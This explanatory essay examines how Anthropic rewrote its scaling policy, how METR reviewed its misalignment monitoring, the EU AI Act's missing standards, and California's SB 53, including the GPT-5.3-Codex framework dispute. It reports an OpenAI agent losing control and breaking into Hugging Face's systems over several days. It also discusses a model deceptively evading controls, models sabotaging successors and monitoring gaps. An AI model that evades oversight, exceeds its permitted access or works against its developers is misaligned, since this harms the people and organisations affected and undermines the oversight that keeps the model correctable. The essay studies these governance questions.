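On 31 March 2025, Anthropic published version 2.1, which dropped the promise to define each level in advance. According to the changelog, keeping it would "add unnecessary complexity", because dangerous abilities don't come in neat groups. For instance, a model might be excellent at hacking but poor at biology, so a single ASL-4 test would suit neither field. Anthropic instead promised to reconsider its whole list of capability thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards.

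That is a fair criticism of numbered levels, but it doesn't explain why Anthropic had to drop the deadline. Anthropic could have promised to define the next threshold and its tests separately for each field. The new promise is also weaker, since a company can reconsider a list without changing it.

Anthropic had done part of the promised work, however. Version 2.1 added a threshold for models that could substantially help moderately resourced governments develop weapons of mass destruction. It also split an existing threshold for AI research into two, one for automating the work of junior researchers and one for dramatically speeding up progress. Anthropic also kept the ban. In its summary of version 2.1, the company's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards.

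On 22 May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 safeguards, the first time it had used that level. It could no longer rule out that the model would help people with basic technical training make biological or chemical weapons, though it had not established that the model needed the safeguards. Anthropic had still not published a complete standard for ASL-4.

The journalist Garrison Lovely then accused Anthropic in his newsletter *Obsolete* of quietly backing away from its safety commitments. The changelog discloses the change and gives the reason. But Anthropic's log of updates, which is shorter and easier to find, describes version 2.1 as "minor updates" and mentions the new promise to reconsider the thresholds but not the promise it replaced.

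The promise no longer existed when Anthropic released Opus 4, so the release didn't break it. Whether Anthropic broke it earlier depends on when it trained the model. Training and testing a large model usually takes months, so Anthropic may well have been working on Opus 4 while the deadline was still in force.

Eight days before the release, Anthropic had also narrowed its ASL-3 security standard. Version 2.2 of the policy excluded protection against theft by sophisticated insiders, such as a skilled employee with access to the model. The policy had previously excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working under a foreign government's control. Anthropic argued that the danger at this level came from large numbers of people using a model without safeguards, and that this was more likely to result from people tricking the safeguards than from theft. It added that few employees would be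 able to steal the model. The argument is plausible, but Anthropic relaxed the standard just before it had to meet it.

### Why Anthropic gave up the pause

On 10 February 2026, Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the lower of the two thresholds for AI research. But it admitted that ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and took more subjective judgment than it would have liked. If the model had reached the threshold, the policy would have required Anthropic to identify the most pressing dangers from a misaligned model and explain how it had reduced them. Anthropic published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model anyway.

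Two weeks later, Anthropic (2026) announced version 3.0, a complete rewrite of the policy. It no longer commits Anthropic to pausing unilaterally, and it leaves no higher ASLs to be defined later. Anthropic still uses the term ASL for safeguards that already exist. For future models, it found a specific list of safeguards "overly rigid" and now prefers to say what a developer should be able to argue about the remaining risk.

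Anthropic's main reason is that the risk to the world depends on what every developer does. If it paused while others went ahead with weaker protections, the least careful companies would set the pace, and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research on the best models. It acknowledges that this situation "has not yet arisen". The policy therefore separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do, which it can't promise to do alone.

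In a 2023 footnote, Anthropic had taken almost the opposite position. It measured the danger of its models against a world without other companies' models, to avoid a "race to the bottom". It wrote that another company having a dangerous model did not make it acceptable for Anthropic to have one too. Several AI companies were already competing in 2023, but Anthropic was further from having to act on its promise then.

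Version 3.0 replaced the general promise to pause with commitments that depend on the competition. These commitments apply to "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross a threshold for automating AI research.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close | To delay development and release until it can strongly argue that catastrophic risk is contained |
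| It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk | To match or exceed their protection, and to delay until it does |
| A competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could afford | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

Suppose Anthropic and two competitors are close to each other, and one of the competitors is careless. Neither of Anthropic's promises to delay applies, because it has no clear lead and its competitors haven't all contained the risk. The same is true if Anthropic doesn't know how careful its competitors are. Competition is most dangerous in these two situations, and in both the default is to continue.

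Anthropic did keep some checks on itself. It has to publish a risk report every three to six months. If it justifies going ahead largely by pointing to risks other developers are already creating, its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust have to approve the report. In version 3.1, from April 2026, Anthropic stated more clearly that it was free to pause in other situations, as it always had been.

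### Did the open levels encourage the wrong decisions?

Holden Karnofsky of Anthropic gave another reason for the rewrite, which was the old policy's effect on the company's own staff. He thought ASL-3 had worked well because its goals were difficult but clear enough to work towards. They pushed Anthropic to make its models harder to jailbreak, or trick into ignoring their safeguards. One result was a set of classifiers, which are separate AI models that screen requests and answers for help with weapons.

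Karnofsky argued that the higher levels had a different effect, creating pressure to find that models fell short of the threshold. Nobody knew exactly what these levels would require, but meeting them would clearly be very expensive and might be impossible within a few years. If staff concluded that a model had crossed the threshold, the company might have to stop. An inconclusive test would then tend to count as reassurance.

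Karnofsky works for Anthropic and was defending its decision, but other evidence supports him. Anthropic had declared Opus 4.6 below the research threshold while admitting that its evidence was getting weaker. OpenAI didn't declare Astra Critical until the day it declared the safeguards sufficient. In both cases, the finding that would have burdened the company came late or not at all.

Anthropic could have reduced this pressure without giving up the pause, however. The pressure arose because the requirement was undefined and the company judged its own models. Anthropic could have defined ASL-4 in 2024, when no model was near it and a strict definition would have had few drawbacks, or let an outside body decide whether a model had crossed the threshold. The deadline in version 1.0 was meant to ensure that ASL-4 was defined early, but Anthropic removed it.

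Anthropic replaced the undefined levels with the Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of goals it considers ambitious but achievable. The goals aren't binding, but Anthropic publicly grades its progress and says it will try not to weaken a goal merely because it can't reach it.

One goal gives Karnofsky's argument some support. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records a goal, set in February 2026, to match the combined ability of its bug bounty participants, who are paid for the flaws they report, to find jailbreaks. The goal covered only the classifiers against chemical and biological weapons, and the deadline was 1 January 2027. Anthropic built an automated system, compared it with the results of bounties it had run between April and September, and declared the goal complete on 6 October, almost three months early. Anthropic judged the result itself, but it did the work,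 and the goal had a clear comparison and a deadline.

The Centre for the Governance of AI, a research institute, approved of parts of the rewrite and had concerns about others. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, was more critical. In a list quoted in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he wrote that version 3 "abandons unilateral commitments to slow or stop" when Anthropic can't give enough assurance about the risks. He also objected to Anthropic's separate compliance framework, which he said placed no binding limits on how the company used models internally. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied at length in October 2026. By Mowshowitz's account, Amodei defended both documents as necessary for flexibility and listed costly steps Anthropic had taken for safety, including strong safeguards against biological weapons and support for California's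 AI safety law.

Amodei's list is relevant to whether Anthropic cares about safety, but Calvin's complaint was about what Anthropic had promised. A company can behave well for years without a binding rule. The rule matters when behaving well requires major sacrifices, and outsiders then have no other way to predict what the company will do.

### A threshold that was hard to define

With the higher levels gone, the most important open question was how to define the point at which AI had begun to automate AI research. Anthropic changed its definition in almost every major version of its policy.

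| Version | When a model or the company reaches the threshold |
|---|---|
| 1.0, September 2023 | The model passes half of a set of tasks that show early signs of autonomy |
| 2.0, October 2024 | The tasks only prompt more testing; a new threshold covers models that significantly advance AI development |
| 2.1, March 2025 | Two thresholds: automating junior research work, and dramatically speeding up progress |
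| 3.0, February 2026 | AI compresses two years of progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one |
| 3.1, April 2026 | The same, but clearly referring to progress in AI's abilities and not to researchers' productivity |
| 3.4, July 2026 | Progress doubles, AI research by AI is a plausible cause, and further acceleration is likely |

Versions 3.2 and 3.3, from April and May 2026, did not change this threshold. Version 3.2 let the Long-Term Benefit Trust request outside reviews of risk reports and approve the reviewers, and version 3.3 revised the threshold for new chemical and biological weapons.

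The change in version 3.1 matters because doubling researchers' productivity need not double progress. Researchers who can run twice as many experiments may still have to wait for the same computers. In Anthropic's example of doubled progress, computing power triples in a normal year and training methods become three times as efficient, so effective compute grows to 3 × 3 = 9 times its starting level. Doubling the rate of progress would fit two such years into one, bringing effective compute to 9 × 9 = 81 times its starting level.

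Under version 3.4, Anthropic considers the threshold met if all of the following are true:

1. It observes or expects twice the rate of progress that it would otherwise expect, and twice the fastest rate it had sustained over at least three generations of models without much help from AI.
2. It is plausible that automated research caused a substantial part of the increase, as opposed to more staff or more computers.
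3. If the trend continues, progress seems likely to accelerate further.

The threshold is also met if AI models could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, which the company takes to mean within a factor of five.

The third condition settled a question that had come up in discussion, which was whether AI could meet the threshold by only offsetting a slowdown. Suppose a chip shortage would have cut growth in effective compute from 9 times a year to 3, and AI tools bring it back to 9. By Anthropic's arithmetic, AI has doubled the rate of progress, but the overall rate is no faster than before, so the threshold isn't met. Anthropic argues that the shortage and the speedup from AI may keep offsetting each other, and that the threshold should mark the start of "dramatic recursive self-improvement", in which AI builds better AI faster and faster.

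That definition is consistent, but it leaves out the risk of a model sabotaging its successor, which doesn't depend on whether chips are scarce. In the example, half of the company's progress depends on work that AI does, and the people in charge may already be struggling to check it. Anthropic covers some of this risk with a separate threshold for misaligned models in high-stakes settings.

Anthropic wrote in version 3.4 that the research threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". This supports its 2023 argument against defining ASL-4 too early, since three years of experience produced no easy test. But the difficulty also grew as the models improved. A simple, cautious limit would have stopped nobody in 2023, whereas by 2026 every choice of wording could affect whether models Anthropic was already using had crossed the threshold.

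### What outside reviewers found

In Version 3, Anthropic promises to work towards regular outside reviews of its risk reports. METR (2026) reviewed the section on automated research in the first report, from February 2026, and published both an original and an updated review in May. It expected Anthropic to revise the public report to match changes described in the updated review.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) then argued, among other things, that the company's models were unlikely to have strong hidden abilities and that its monitoring would probably prevent most of the serious harms from misalignment. METR reviewed the misalignment section in October, working only from Anthropic's internal version of the report (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). Anthropic could have vetoed the review or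 redacted parts of it, but did neither.

Jurkovic and colleagues' best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophe low as of July, mainly because the models weren't capable enough, and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version made them think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

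An argument that relies on models' limited abilities gets weaker with each new model. Once that argument fails, Anthropic will need evidence that its models won't work against the company. In 2023, Anthropic guessed that ASL-4 would require this evidence. Three years later, it had strengthened its tests and monitoring, but METR didn't think they could yet show that the models wouldn't work against Anthropic.

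METR had much better access for its next two documents, both published on 5 November. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the research threshold, which METR described as an early warning.

The evidence for this is mostly secret. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the reviewers had found most informative. Anthropic told them it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster, which is a real danger. METR was free to publish its main conclusions and listed the kinds of evidence it couldn't discuss. Both METR and Anthropic's researchers were quite unsure how to interpret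 much of that evidence. Readers can see that the reviewers and the company disagreed about the threshold, but they can't tell who was right.

### The threshold arrives

Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public in late 2026. In a version of its investor documents filed on 2 November, it warned that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Ghosts in the Machine's *Anthropic* (2026), a news briefing, reported that Anthropic also disclosed in the filing that it had once failed to notice such an acceleration until after it happened, and that it might rewrite the policy.

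On 10 November Anthropic filed another version, in which it decided that the threshold was met. Zinner (2026) explains in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that Anthropic based this decision on the models it expected to build and its overall rate of progress, not on what its current models had done. A day earlier, Anthropic had stated in its report on Claude Mythos 5.2 that the model had probably not met the threshold, though the company was uncertain. Zinner points out that the two statements are compatible, because the report was about a single model and the decision was about the company's direction.

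Basing the decision on expected progress was sensible, because Anthropic can measure a rate of progress only in retrospect and had missed an acceleration before. The words "or expect" in version 3.4 let it act without waiting for proof, much as OpenAI did when it tightened security for Astra.

The decision also fits Karnofsky's theory. Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold only after removing the requirement to pause, so the announcement had much less serious consequences for the company. But the theory can't be the whole explanation, because Anthropic changed the policy in February and made the announcement in November, five days after METR published its doubts, and AI had advanced a great deal between February and November.

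Under version 1.0, a comparable finding would probably have stopped training until Anthropic had defined and introduced stronger safeguards, because a model that greatly speeds up AI development is close to one of its 2023 guesses about ASL-4. The consequences under version 3.4 are more modest. If a risk report covers a highly capable model and leaves out so much that the public can't assess its conclusions, Anthropic has to give an outside reviewer a nearly complete version. The commitments that depend on competitors may also apply. But "highly capable" describes a model that crosses the threshold, and Anthropic's decision was about models it didn't have yet, so it isn't clear whether these duties began on 10 November or will begin when such a model exists.

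Anthropic did slow down, but voluntarily. In the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Amodei (2026) announced that the company had delayed the main training run for its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. He said no incident had prompted the delay. Smaller research projects continued. As an experiment, Anthropic would also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model in research on making models more capable.

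Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the company has also paused the general release of new advanced models until its filters against misuse improve.

These steps weaken the claim that Anthropic would never pause unless a rule required it. They also differ from the pause it promised in 2023, which would have lasted until specified safeguards were in place. Amodei announced the training delay as a number of weeks. If security is still inadequate in January, Anthropic can extend the delay or start training. Amodei still thinks a general halt to AI development is neither feasible nor desirable, though he writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe AI could not be built safely. He calls the company's measures first steps and hopes to formalise them.

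Anthropic has meanwhile deferred another question. In a roadmap dated 19 October 2026, it promised a framework by 15 January 2027 on how fast AI development should proceed, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026). It suggested that rules about releasing dangerous models may not be enough without rules about the speed of research. Whether Anthropic meets that date is easier to check than whether a model has reached ASL-3. But the framework is a roadmap goal, so Anthropic can miss the date and still follow its policy, and the policy doesn't require the delayed training run to wait for the framework.

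## What happens when a law relies on specifications that are unfinished or open?

Anthropic can miss its January date without breaking its own policy, and a company that breaks a voluntary policy usually faces only criticism. Legislators in the European Union and California have tried to change this by giving specifications legal force. The EU relied on technical standards that nobody had written yet, and California relied on the safety frameworks that AI companies write for themselves.

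### Europe's missing standards

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, places detailed duties on developers of "high-risk" AI. This category includes AI for certain listed uses, such as screening job applicants or deciding who gets a loan, and AI that performs safety functions in regulated products, such as lifts and medical devices. Developers must reduce risks until what remains is "judged to be acceptable", much the same phrase as in the EU's medical device rules. The system must also have an "appropriate" level of accuracy.

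A company that sells software for ranking job applicants can't test its product against the word "appropriate". The EU planned to supply the detail through harmonised standards, as it does for medical devices:

1. The European Commission asks the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to write standards for particular duties.
2. A committee of experts drafts them, and national standards bodies comment and vote.
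3. The Commission checks each standard and publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal.
4. Authorities then presume that a system that follows the standard meets the duties it covers, unless they find evidence to the contrary.

A developer may ignore the standards, but then has to show in some other way that its system complies with the law. For some biometric systems, such as face recognition, following the standards also lets the developer avoid an inspection by an outside body.

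The Commission made its request in May 2023 and set a deadline of April 2025. Two years is short for a standard that needs consensus among many countries, and the Act's text was still changing for much of the first year. The committee also couldn't simply adopt ISO/IEC 42001, because that standard covers how an organisation manages AI, while the Act covers the risks a product poses to people's health, safety and fundamental rights. Engineers have much less experience testing whether a hiring tool respects fundamental rights than testing whether a lift is safe.

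CEN and CENELEC missed the deadline. In October 2025 they took exceptional measures to speed up the work. Small groups of experts could finish the late drafts, and a standard could skip its final vote if national bodies had already approved the draft. The two organizations aimed to have the main standards ready by the end of 2026.

### Moving the deadline

In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying the high-risk duties as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. The European Parliament and the member states agreed on a different version in May 2026.

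| High-risk AI | Original start | Commission's proposal | May 2026 agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listed uses, such as hiring and lending | 2 August 2026 | 6 months after the Commission confirms that standards or other support is ready; 2 December 2027 at the latest | 2 December 2027 |
| Regulated products, such as lifts | 2 August 2027 | 12 months after that confirmation; 2 August 2028 at the latest | 2 August 2028 |

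Under the original Act, the duties would have started whether or not the standards existed. Developers would have had to guess what "appropriate" meant, but they would have had a strong incentive to help finish the standards. The Commission's proposal would have weakened that incentive, since companies whose employees sit on the drafting committee could have gained time by working slowly. The fixed dates restore some of the incentive, but legislators have already moved the dates once, and companies may expect them to do so again.

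The Act also let the Commission write its own technical rules, called common specifications, if the standards bodies failed to deliver standards. Doing so could have filled the gap without delaying the duties, but the Commission would have faced the same technical problems with less help from industry.

Under the new dates, the first high-risk duties begin in December 2027. Even if CEN and CENELEC finish the standards on time, the Commission has to check them before anyone can rely on the presumption of conformity.

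The delay will also have lasting effects, because the high-risk duties generally don't apply to a system already on the market when they start, unless its design later changes significantly. A hiring tool first sold in November 2027 could therefore stay outside these rules for years. Discrimination and data protection laws still apply to it, but an applicant may find it hard to prove discrimination without the records that the AI Act would have required.

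### A code that lets companies define acceptable risk

The Act's separate duties for general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, began in August 2025. Companies that provide the most capable models must also assess and reduce "systemic" risks, meaning large-scale harms to public health, safety or society. No harmonised standard existed for these duties either, so the EU had independent experts lead the writing of a Code of Practice, published in July 2025. Companies may use the Code to show that they comply until a standard is available.

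Under the Code's safety chapter, each signatory must assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. It must then decide whether each risk is acceptable, using criteria it sets itself. The Code restricts the form of these criteria. A signatory normally has to define measurable tiers based on a model's capabilities, include at least one tier that the model hasn't reached, and justify its choices. It also has to allow a safety margin for errors in its tests. If a risk isn't acceptable, the signatory must take measures such as adding safeguards, restricting the model or withholding it.

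Suppose one company considers the risk from biological weapons unacceptable once a model can guide a beginner through making a known virus, while another considers it unacceptable once a model can help an expert design a new virus. Both thresholds are measurable, but the same model could be too dangerous for the first company to sell and acceptable to the second.

Under ISO 14971, a device maker also writes its own criteria for acceptable risk, but the Code adds a regulator who can read the reasoning. Signatories must give their frameworks and model reports to the Commission's AI Office. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand changes and to fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It could therefore tell the second company that its threshold is too lenient. The public may learn little about such an exchange, because companies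 need to publish only summaries, and only where these help to assess or reduce the risks.

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed the whole Code, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign. A company that doesn't sign still has to obey the Act, but must find its own way to show that it does.

### California makes companies keep their own promises

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. It requires a "large frontier developer" to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, according to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025). The term covers companies that have annual revenue above $500 million and have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations.

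The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable danger that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The model must have caused the harm in certain ways, such as by carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight. But the law sets no acceptable probability for such an event. The framework has to describe how the company "approaches" ten subjects, including its capability thresholds and the risks of using models internally, but the company chooses the thresholds and safeguards.

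A company may change the rules in its framework. If a change is material, the company has to publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. It can therefore lawfully weaken the framework, but it can't leave a strict rule in the text and ignore it.

Only the state's attorney general can sue for a violation, and the maximum penalty is $1 million. An earlier version of the bill set the maximum at $10 million, according to a California State Assembly analysis. The law doesn't explain how to count violations, so a company that lacks a required safeguard for 100 days might have committed one violation or 100. If it counts as one, the penalty would hardly matter to OpenAI. Gallagher puts the company's value at $730 billion in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*. Relative to that value, a $1 million fine is equivalent to a fine of about 14 cents for a person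 with $100,000.

### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public dispute over SB 53 began within six weeks of the law taking effect. On 5 February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first it treated as having High cybersecurity capability. The Midas Project, a watchdog group for which Gallagher writes, alleged that OpenAI had not put in place the misalignment safeguards that its own Preparedness Framework required.

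The rule comes from a table in which OpenAI lists the danger and the safeguards for each capability level. The entries for High cybersecurity capability are roughly as follows.

| Column | Entry |
|---|---|
| Capability | The model automates whole attacks on reasonably well-protected targets, or automates finding and exploiting important flaws |
| Risk | Cyberattacks become more frequent and larger. "In conjunction with" long-range autonomy, a model that could bypass OpenAI's controls could also undermine its ability to manage every other risk |
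| Safeguards | Security controls; protection against misuse for external release; protection against misalignment for large-scale internal use |

The Midas Project read the last column literally, to mean that a model with High capability needs protection against misalignment before OpenAI's staff use it on a large scale, whatever its level of autonomy.

OpenAI wrote in its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), a safety report published with the model, that it had "recently realized" the wording was ambiguous. It said it had meant to require these safeguards only for models that also had long-range autonomy, one of its research categories. In *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026), a spokesperson said that the model had not demonstrated such autonomy and that OpenAI was confident it had complied with SB 53.

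### Which reading fits the document?

OpenAI's reading has some support. In its framework, OpenAI calls the safeguards "risk-specific" and tells staff to identify how a harm could plausibly happen before they choose protections against it. If a misaligned model can cause this harm only when it can work alone for a long time, a model without that ability doesn't need the protection.

But the framework already allows that argument. It lists several claims OpenAI could make to show that it is protected against a misaligned model, and the first is that the model can't act autonomously. So the strict reading wouldn't have forced OpenAI to build pointless safeguards. OpenAI could have argued in a formal safeguards report that the model wasn't autonomous enough to be dangerous, but it would have had to explain how it measured autonomy and what result would be good enough.

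It probably couldn't have done that in February. OpenAI admitted in the system card that it had no robust tests or thresholds for long-range autonomy and relied on substitutes. The evidence it did have pointed in both directions:

- Irregular's *Model Evaluation*, by an outside security company, found that the model completed none of its multi-stage attack scenarios. It repeatedly lost track of its reasoning between stages.
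- In OpenAI's own simulated networks, the model completed 12 of 15 attack scenarios, up from 8 for its predecessor. OpenAI saw signs of "improved long-horizon autonomy".
- Testers at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation reported that it was still making progress on difficult hacking tasks after tens of hours.

OpenAI also treated uncertainty about the two abilities differently. It classed the model as High in cybersecurity because it couldn't rule out that the model had reached that level, but for autonomy it relied on a lack of evidence that the model had the ability. The abilities overlap, because one way to reach High is to automate a cyberattack from start to finish, and OpenAI's own example of long-range autonomy is a cyberattack without human direction. It's hard to see how OpenAI could be confident about the model's autonomy when it couldn't rule out High cybersecurity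 ability.

The strict reading fits the document better. On OpenAI's reading, the duty depends on a threshold that OpenAI hadn't set, and the company could postpone the duty by not setting one. Nathan Calvin of Encode wrote on X that the wording "doesn't look ambiguous to me".

The release of GPT-5.3-Codex wasn't necessarily dangerous. OpenAI had been monitoring internal use of its coding models for five months and saw little sign that the model was misaligned. But OpenAI checked the model's actions only afterwards, and it conceded that this monitoring wouldn't have been adequate for a safeguards report on internal use.

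OpenAI could have avoided the dispute by changing the sentence before it released the model and publishing its reasons. Instead, it published its interpretation in the system card on the day of the release and promised to clarify the framework later. In August, it still hadn't published the revision.

### What did the state decide?

In February, the attorney general's office wouldn't tell Nolan whether it was investigating. Neither the office nor a court has since publicly decided which reading was right.

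If the question does reach a court, SB 53 might protect OpenAI's public claim that it complied, because the law's ban on misleading statements exempts those that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances. The duty to follow the framework has no such exception, so a court that preferred the strict reading could still find a violation.

The same safeguard became controversial again after the Hugging Face break-in in July. Fortune (2026) reported that some experts questioned whether OpenAI had properly introduced the protections against misalignment. The agent that broke in ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model, so the incident doesn't show what GPT-5.3-Codex could do, but it does show how quickly OpenAI's condition became important. A letter from fifteen other states' attorneys general, published by the Iowa Attorney General's Office (2026), describes an intrusion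 that lasted several days and involved more than 17,000 actions by the agent, which looks very much like long-range autonomy. OpenAI learned that its agent was responsible only after Hugging Face had detected the attack.

### An intrusion outside the law

SB 53 requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. But the Hugging Face intrusion fell outside the law's disclosure and enforcement rules, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, which cites Politico. It was excluded because of how the law defines a critical safety incident.

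| Type of critical safety incident | The Hugging Face intrusion |
|---|---|
| Someone gains access to, alters or steals a model's weights, causing death or injury | No known injury |
| A catastrophic risk causes actual harm | Far below 50 victims or $1 billion in damage |
| Loss of control causes death or injury | Control was lost, but nobody was hurt |
| A model deceives its developer to evade controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, and catastrophic risk materially increases | Arguable |

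The last row is arguable because the test was designed to provoke hacking rather than deception of OpenAI. But escaping through a software flaw may not count as deception, and the state would also have to show that catastrophic risk had materially increased.

Legislators created part of this gap on purpose. Late in the drafting, they limited some types of incident to those that cause actual harm, according to the California State Assembly's analysis. This spared companies from reporting many minor events, but it also excluded near misses, which often alert regulators to a danger before anyone dies.

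SB 53 requires a state department to recommend, by 1 January 2027 and every year after that, whether to update the law's definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer. This requirement doesn't cover the definition of a critical safety incident.

### The amendments OpenAI asked for

On 21 August 2026, OpenAI asked California to strengthen the law, which it had lobbied against the year before. It wanted the law to require developers to monitor models during training and testing for "conduct that could bypass a third party's security controls" and compromise that party's confidential information. It also wanted stronger cybersecurity requirements throughout development.

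The first change would have covered an intrusion like the one in July. But OpenAI wanted a duty to monitor models, whereas on 3 August Hugging Face's chief executive had called for forcing companies to disclose such attacks. If OpenAI had monitored its agent without disclosing the results, Hugging Face would still have had to discover the intrusion on its own.

*OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports another possible motive, suggested by Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems. Kimura said the new rules could create a "moat" around OpenAI because smaller developers would struggle to pay for the monitoring, though he added that the protections might be necessary anyway. The moat would be smaller if the new duties applied only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue, as SB 53's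 duty to publish a framework does.

OpenAI made its request in the final days of the legislative session, and Politico reported that it was unclear whether the changes could pass in time. There is no sign that they did. OpenAI hadn't said whether it would monitor its models during training if the amendments failed, though it later reported monitoring every use of Astra.

The state then turned to other powers. At the end of September, Attorney General Rob Bonta subpoenaed OpenAI as part of a formal investigation into the Hugging Face incident (*As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). In mid-November, he sued. The announcement, *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), accuses OpenAI of misleading and endangering the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. Scripps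 News' *California AG calls OpenAI a 'public nuisance' in new lawsuit* (2026) reports that the state also calls the company a public nuisance. That legal claim is much older than SB 53, and it allows the state to argue that OpenAI created a danger without first proving what a sentence in the company's framework meant.

### Can a company's own reading become the law?

Lauren Edelman, a sociologist of law at the University of California, Berkeley, studied how American employers responded to the Civil Rights Act of 1964. The Act banned discrimination at work but didn't define it. In her theory of "legal endogeneity", the organisations that a law is supposed to regulate help to decide what it means:

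1. Legislators pass a vague law.
2. Employers and their advisers create visible signs of compliance, such as equal opportunity offices and complaint procedures.
3. These become so common that people treat having them as the same thing as obeying the law.
4. Judges start to accept them as evidence that an employer doesn't discriminate, without checking whether they work.

Edelman argued in a 1992 article that a law is most open to this process when its wording is ambiguous, it emphasises procedures over results, and its enforcement is weak.

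Complaint procedures are her best-known example. Personnel managers promoted them as protection against lawsuits before courts had given them much weight. In 1998 the US Supreme Court ruled that an employer could defend itself against some claims of harassment by a supervisor if it had taken reasonable care to prevent and correct harassment, and the employee had unreasonably failed to use the help available. The ruling made the managers' claim true, because an employer with a complaint procedure now had a much better defence than one without.

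Edelman and four colleagues tested the theory more broadly in *When Organizations Rule* (2011), using a random sample of 1,024 federal court decisions on employment discrimination from 1965 to 1999. Over that period, judges became more likely to infer an employer's compliance from the mere presence of such structures. They were most likely to do so when the plaintiffs had little power and when the case depended on something a judge couldn't observe directly.

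Deferring to a procedure is reasonable if the procedure works. Alexandra Kalev, Frank Dobbin and Erin Kelly studied 708 American workplaces and reported in 2006 that gains for women and Black employees in management were broadest after employers made particular people responsible for diversity, while diversity training achieved little. A judge who gave both measures equal weight would often be wrong.

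SB 53 meets all three of Edelman's conditions. Its main terms are open, it requires a published framework instead of a particular level of safety, and only one official can enforce it. In one respect it goes further than her example, because the company also writes the rule that it later interprets. Gallagher describes two other companies that read their own rules generously:

- xAI promised not to deploy a model that lied more than half the time on a particular test. A week later, it released a coding model that scored 71.9%, and argued that the limit didn't apply to a model designed for coding. This was before SB 53 took effect.
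- Google promised new evaluations after a "material increase in performance". In February 2026 it updated a reasoning mode whose score on one test was 84.6%, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro, and first replied that its existing evaluations still applied. It later added that it had carried out further safety evaluations.

Companies are also writing documents specifically for compliance. Shortly before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy. Gallagher calls the framework significantly thinner than the policy and says it attaches no binding safeguards to its risk tiers. OpenAI now has a separate framework for its legal duties too. If other developers copy these documents, a court may treat them as the normal way to comply.

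Edelman's last step hasn't happened in California, however. OpenAI still follows its own reading, but no judge has accepted it, and the attorney general's lawsuit suggests that the state isn't inclined to defer to the company. The process Edelman described also took decades and many lawsuits. Under SB 53, members of the public can't sue over a broken framework, so judges will have few chances to accept or reject a company's reading.

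The EU's arrangement fits the theory less well because legislators openly decided that following a harmonised standard would count as evidence of compliance. The Commission can also refuse to recognise a weak standard, as it showed when it objected to the European version of ISO 14971. The Code of Practice is closer to what Edelman described. If several companies submit similar criteria for acceptable risk and the AI Office doesn't object, those criteria could become the accepted meaning of the Act without any public decision.

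When a contract term is ambiguous, courts often choose the reading less favourable to the party that wrote it, which discourages ambiguous drafting. SB 53 contains no such rule for safety frameworks. If it did, OpenAI would have had a good reason to find and correct the ambiguity before releasing GPT-5.3-Codex.

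## What do AI models do with questions left open in the rules for their behaviour?

In the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, people at OpenAI decided what an ambiguous sentence in the company's framework meant. With a model specification, a document about how an AI model should behave, the model does much of the interpreting. OpenAI's is called the Model Spec, and Anthropic's is called a constitution. Both companies train their models to follow these documents, and the models then have to apply them to requests the writers never considered.

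### How a model becomes an implementer

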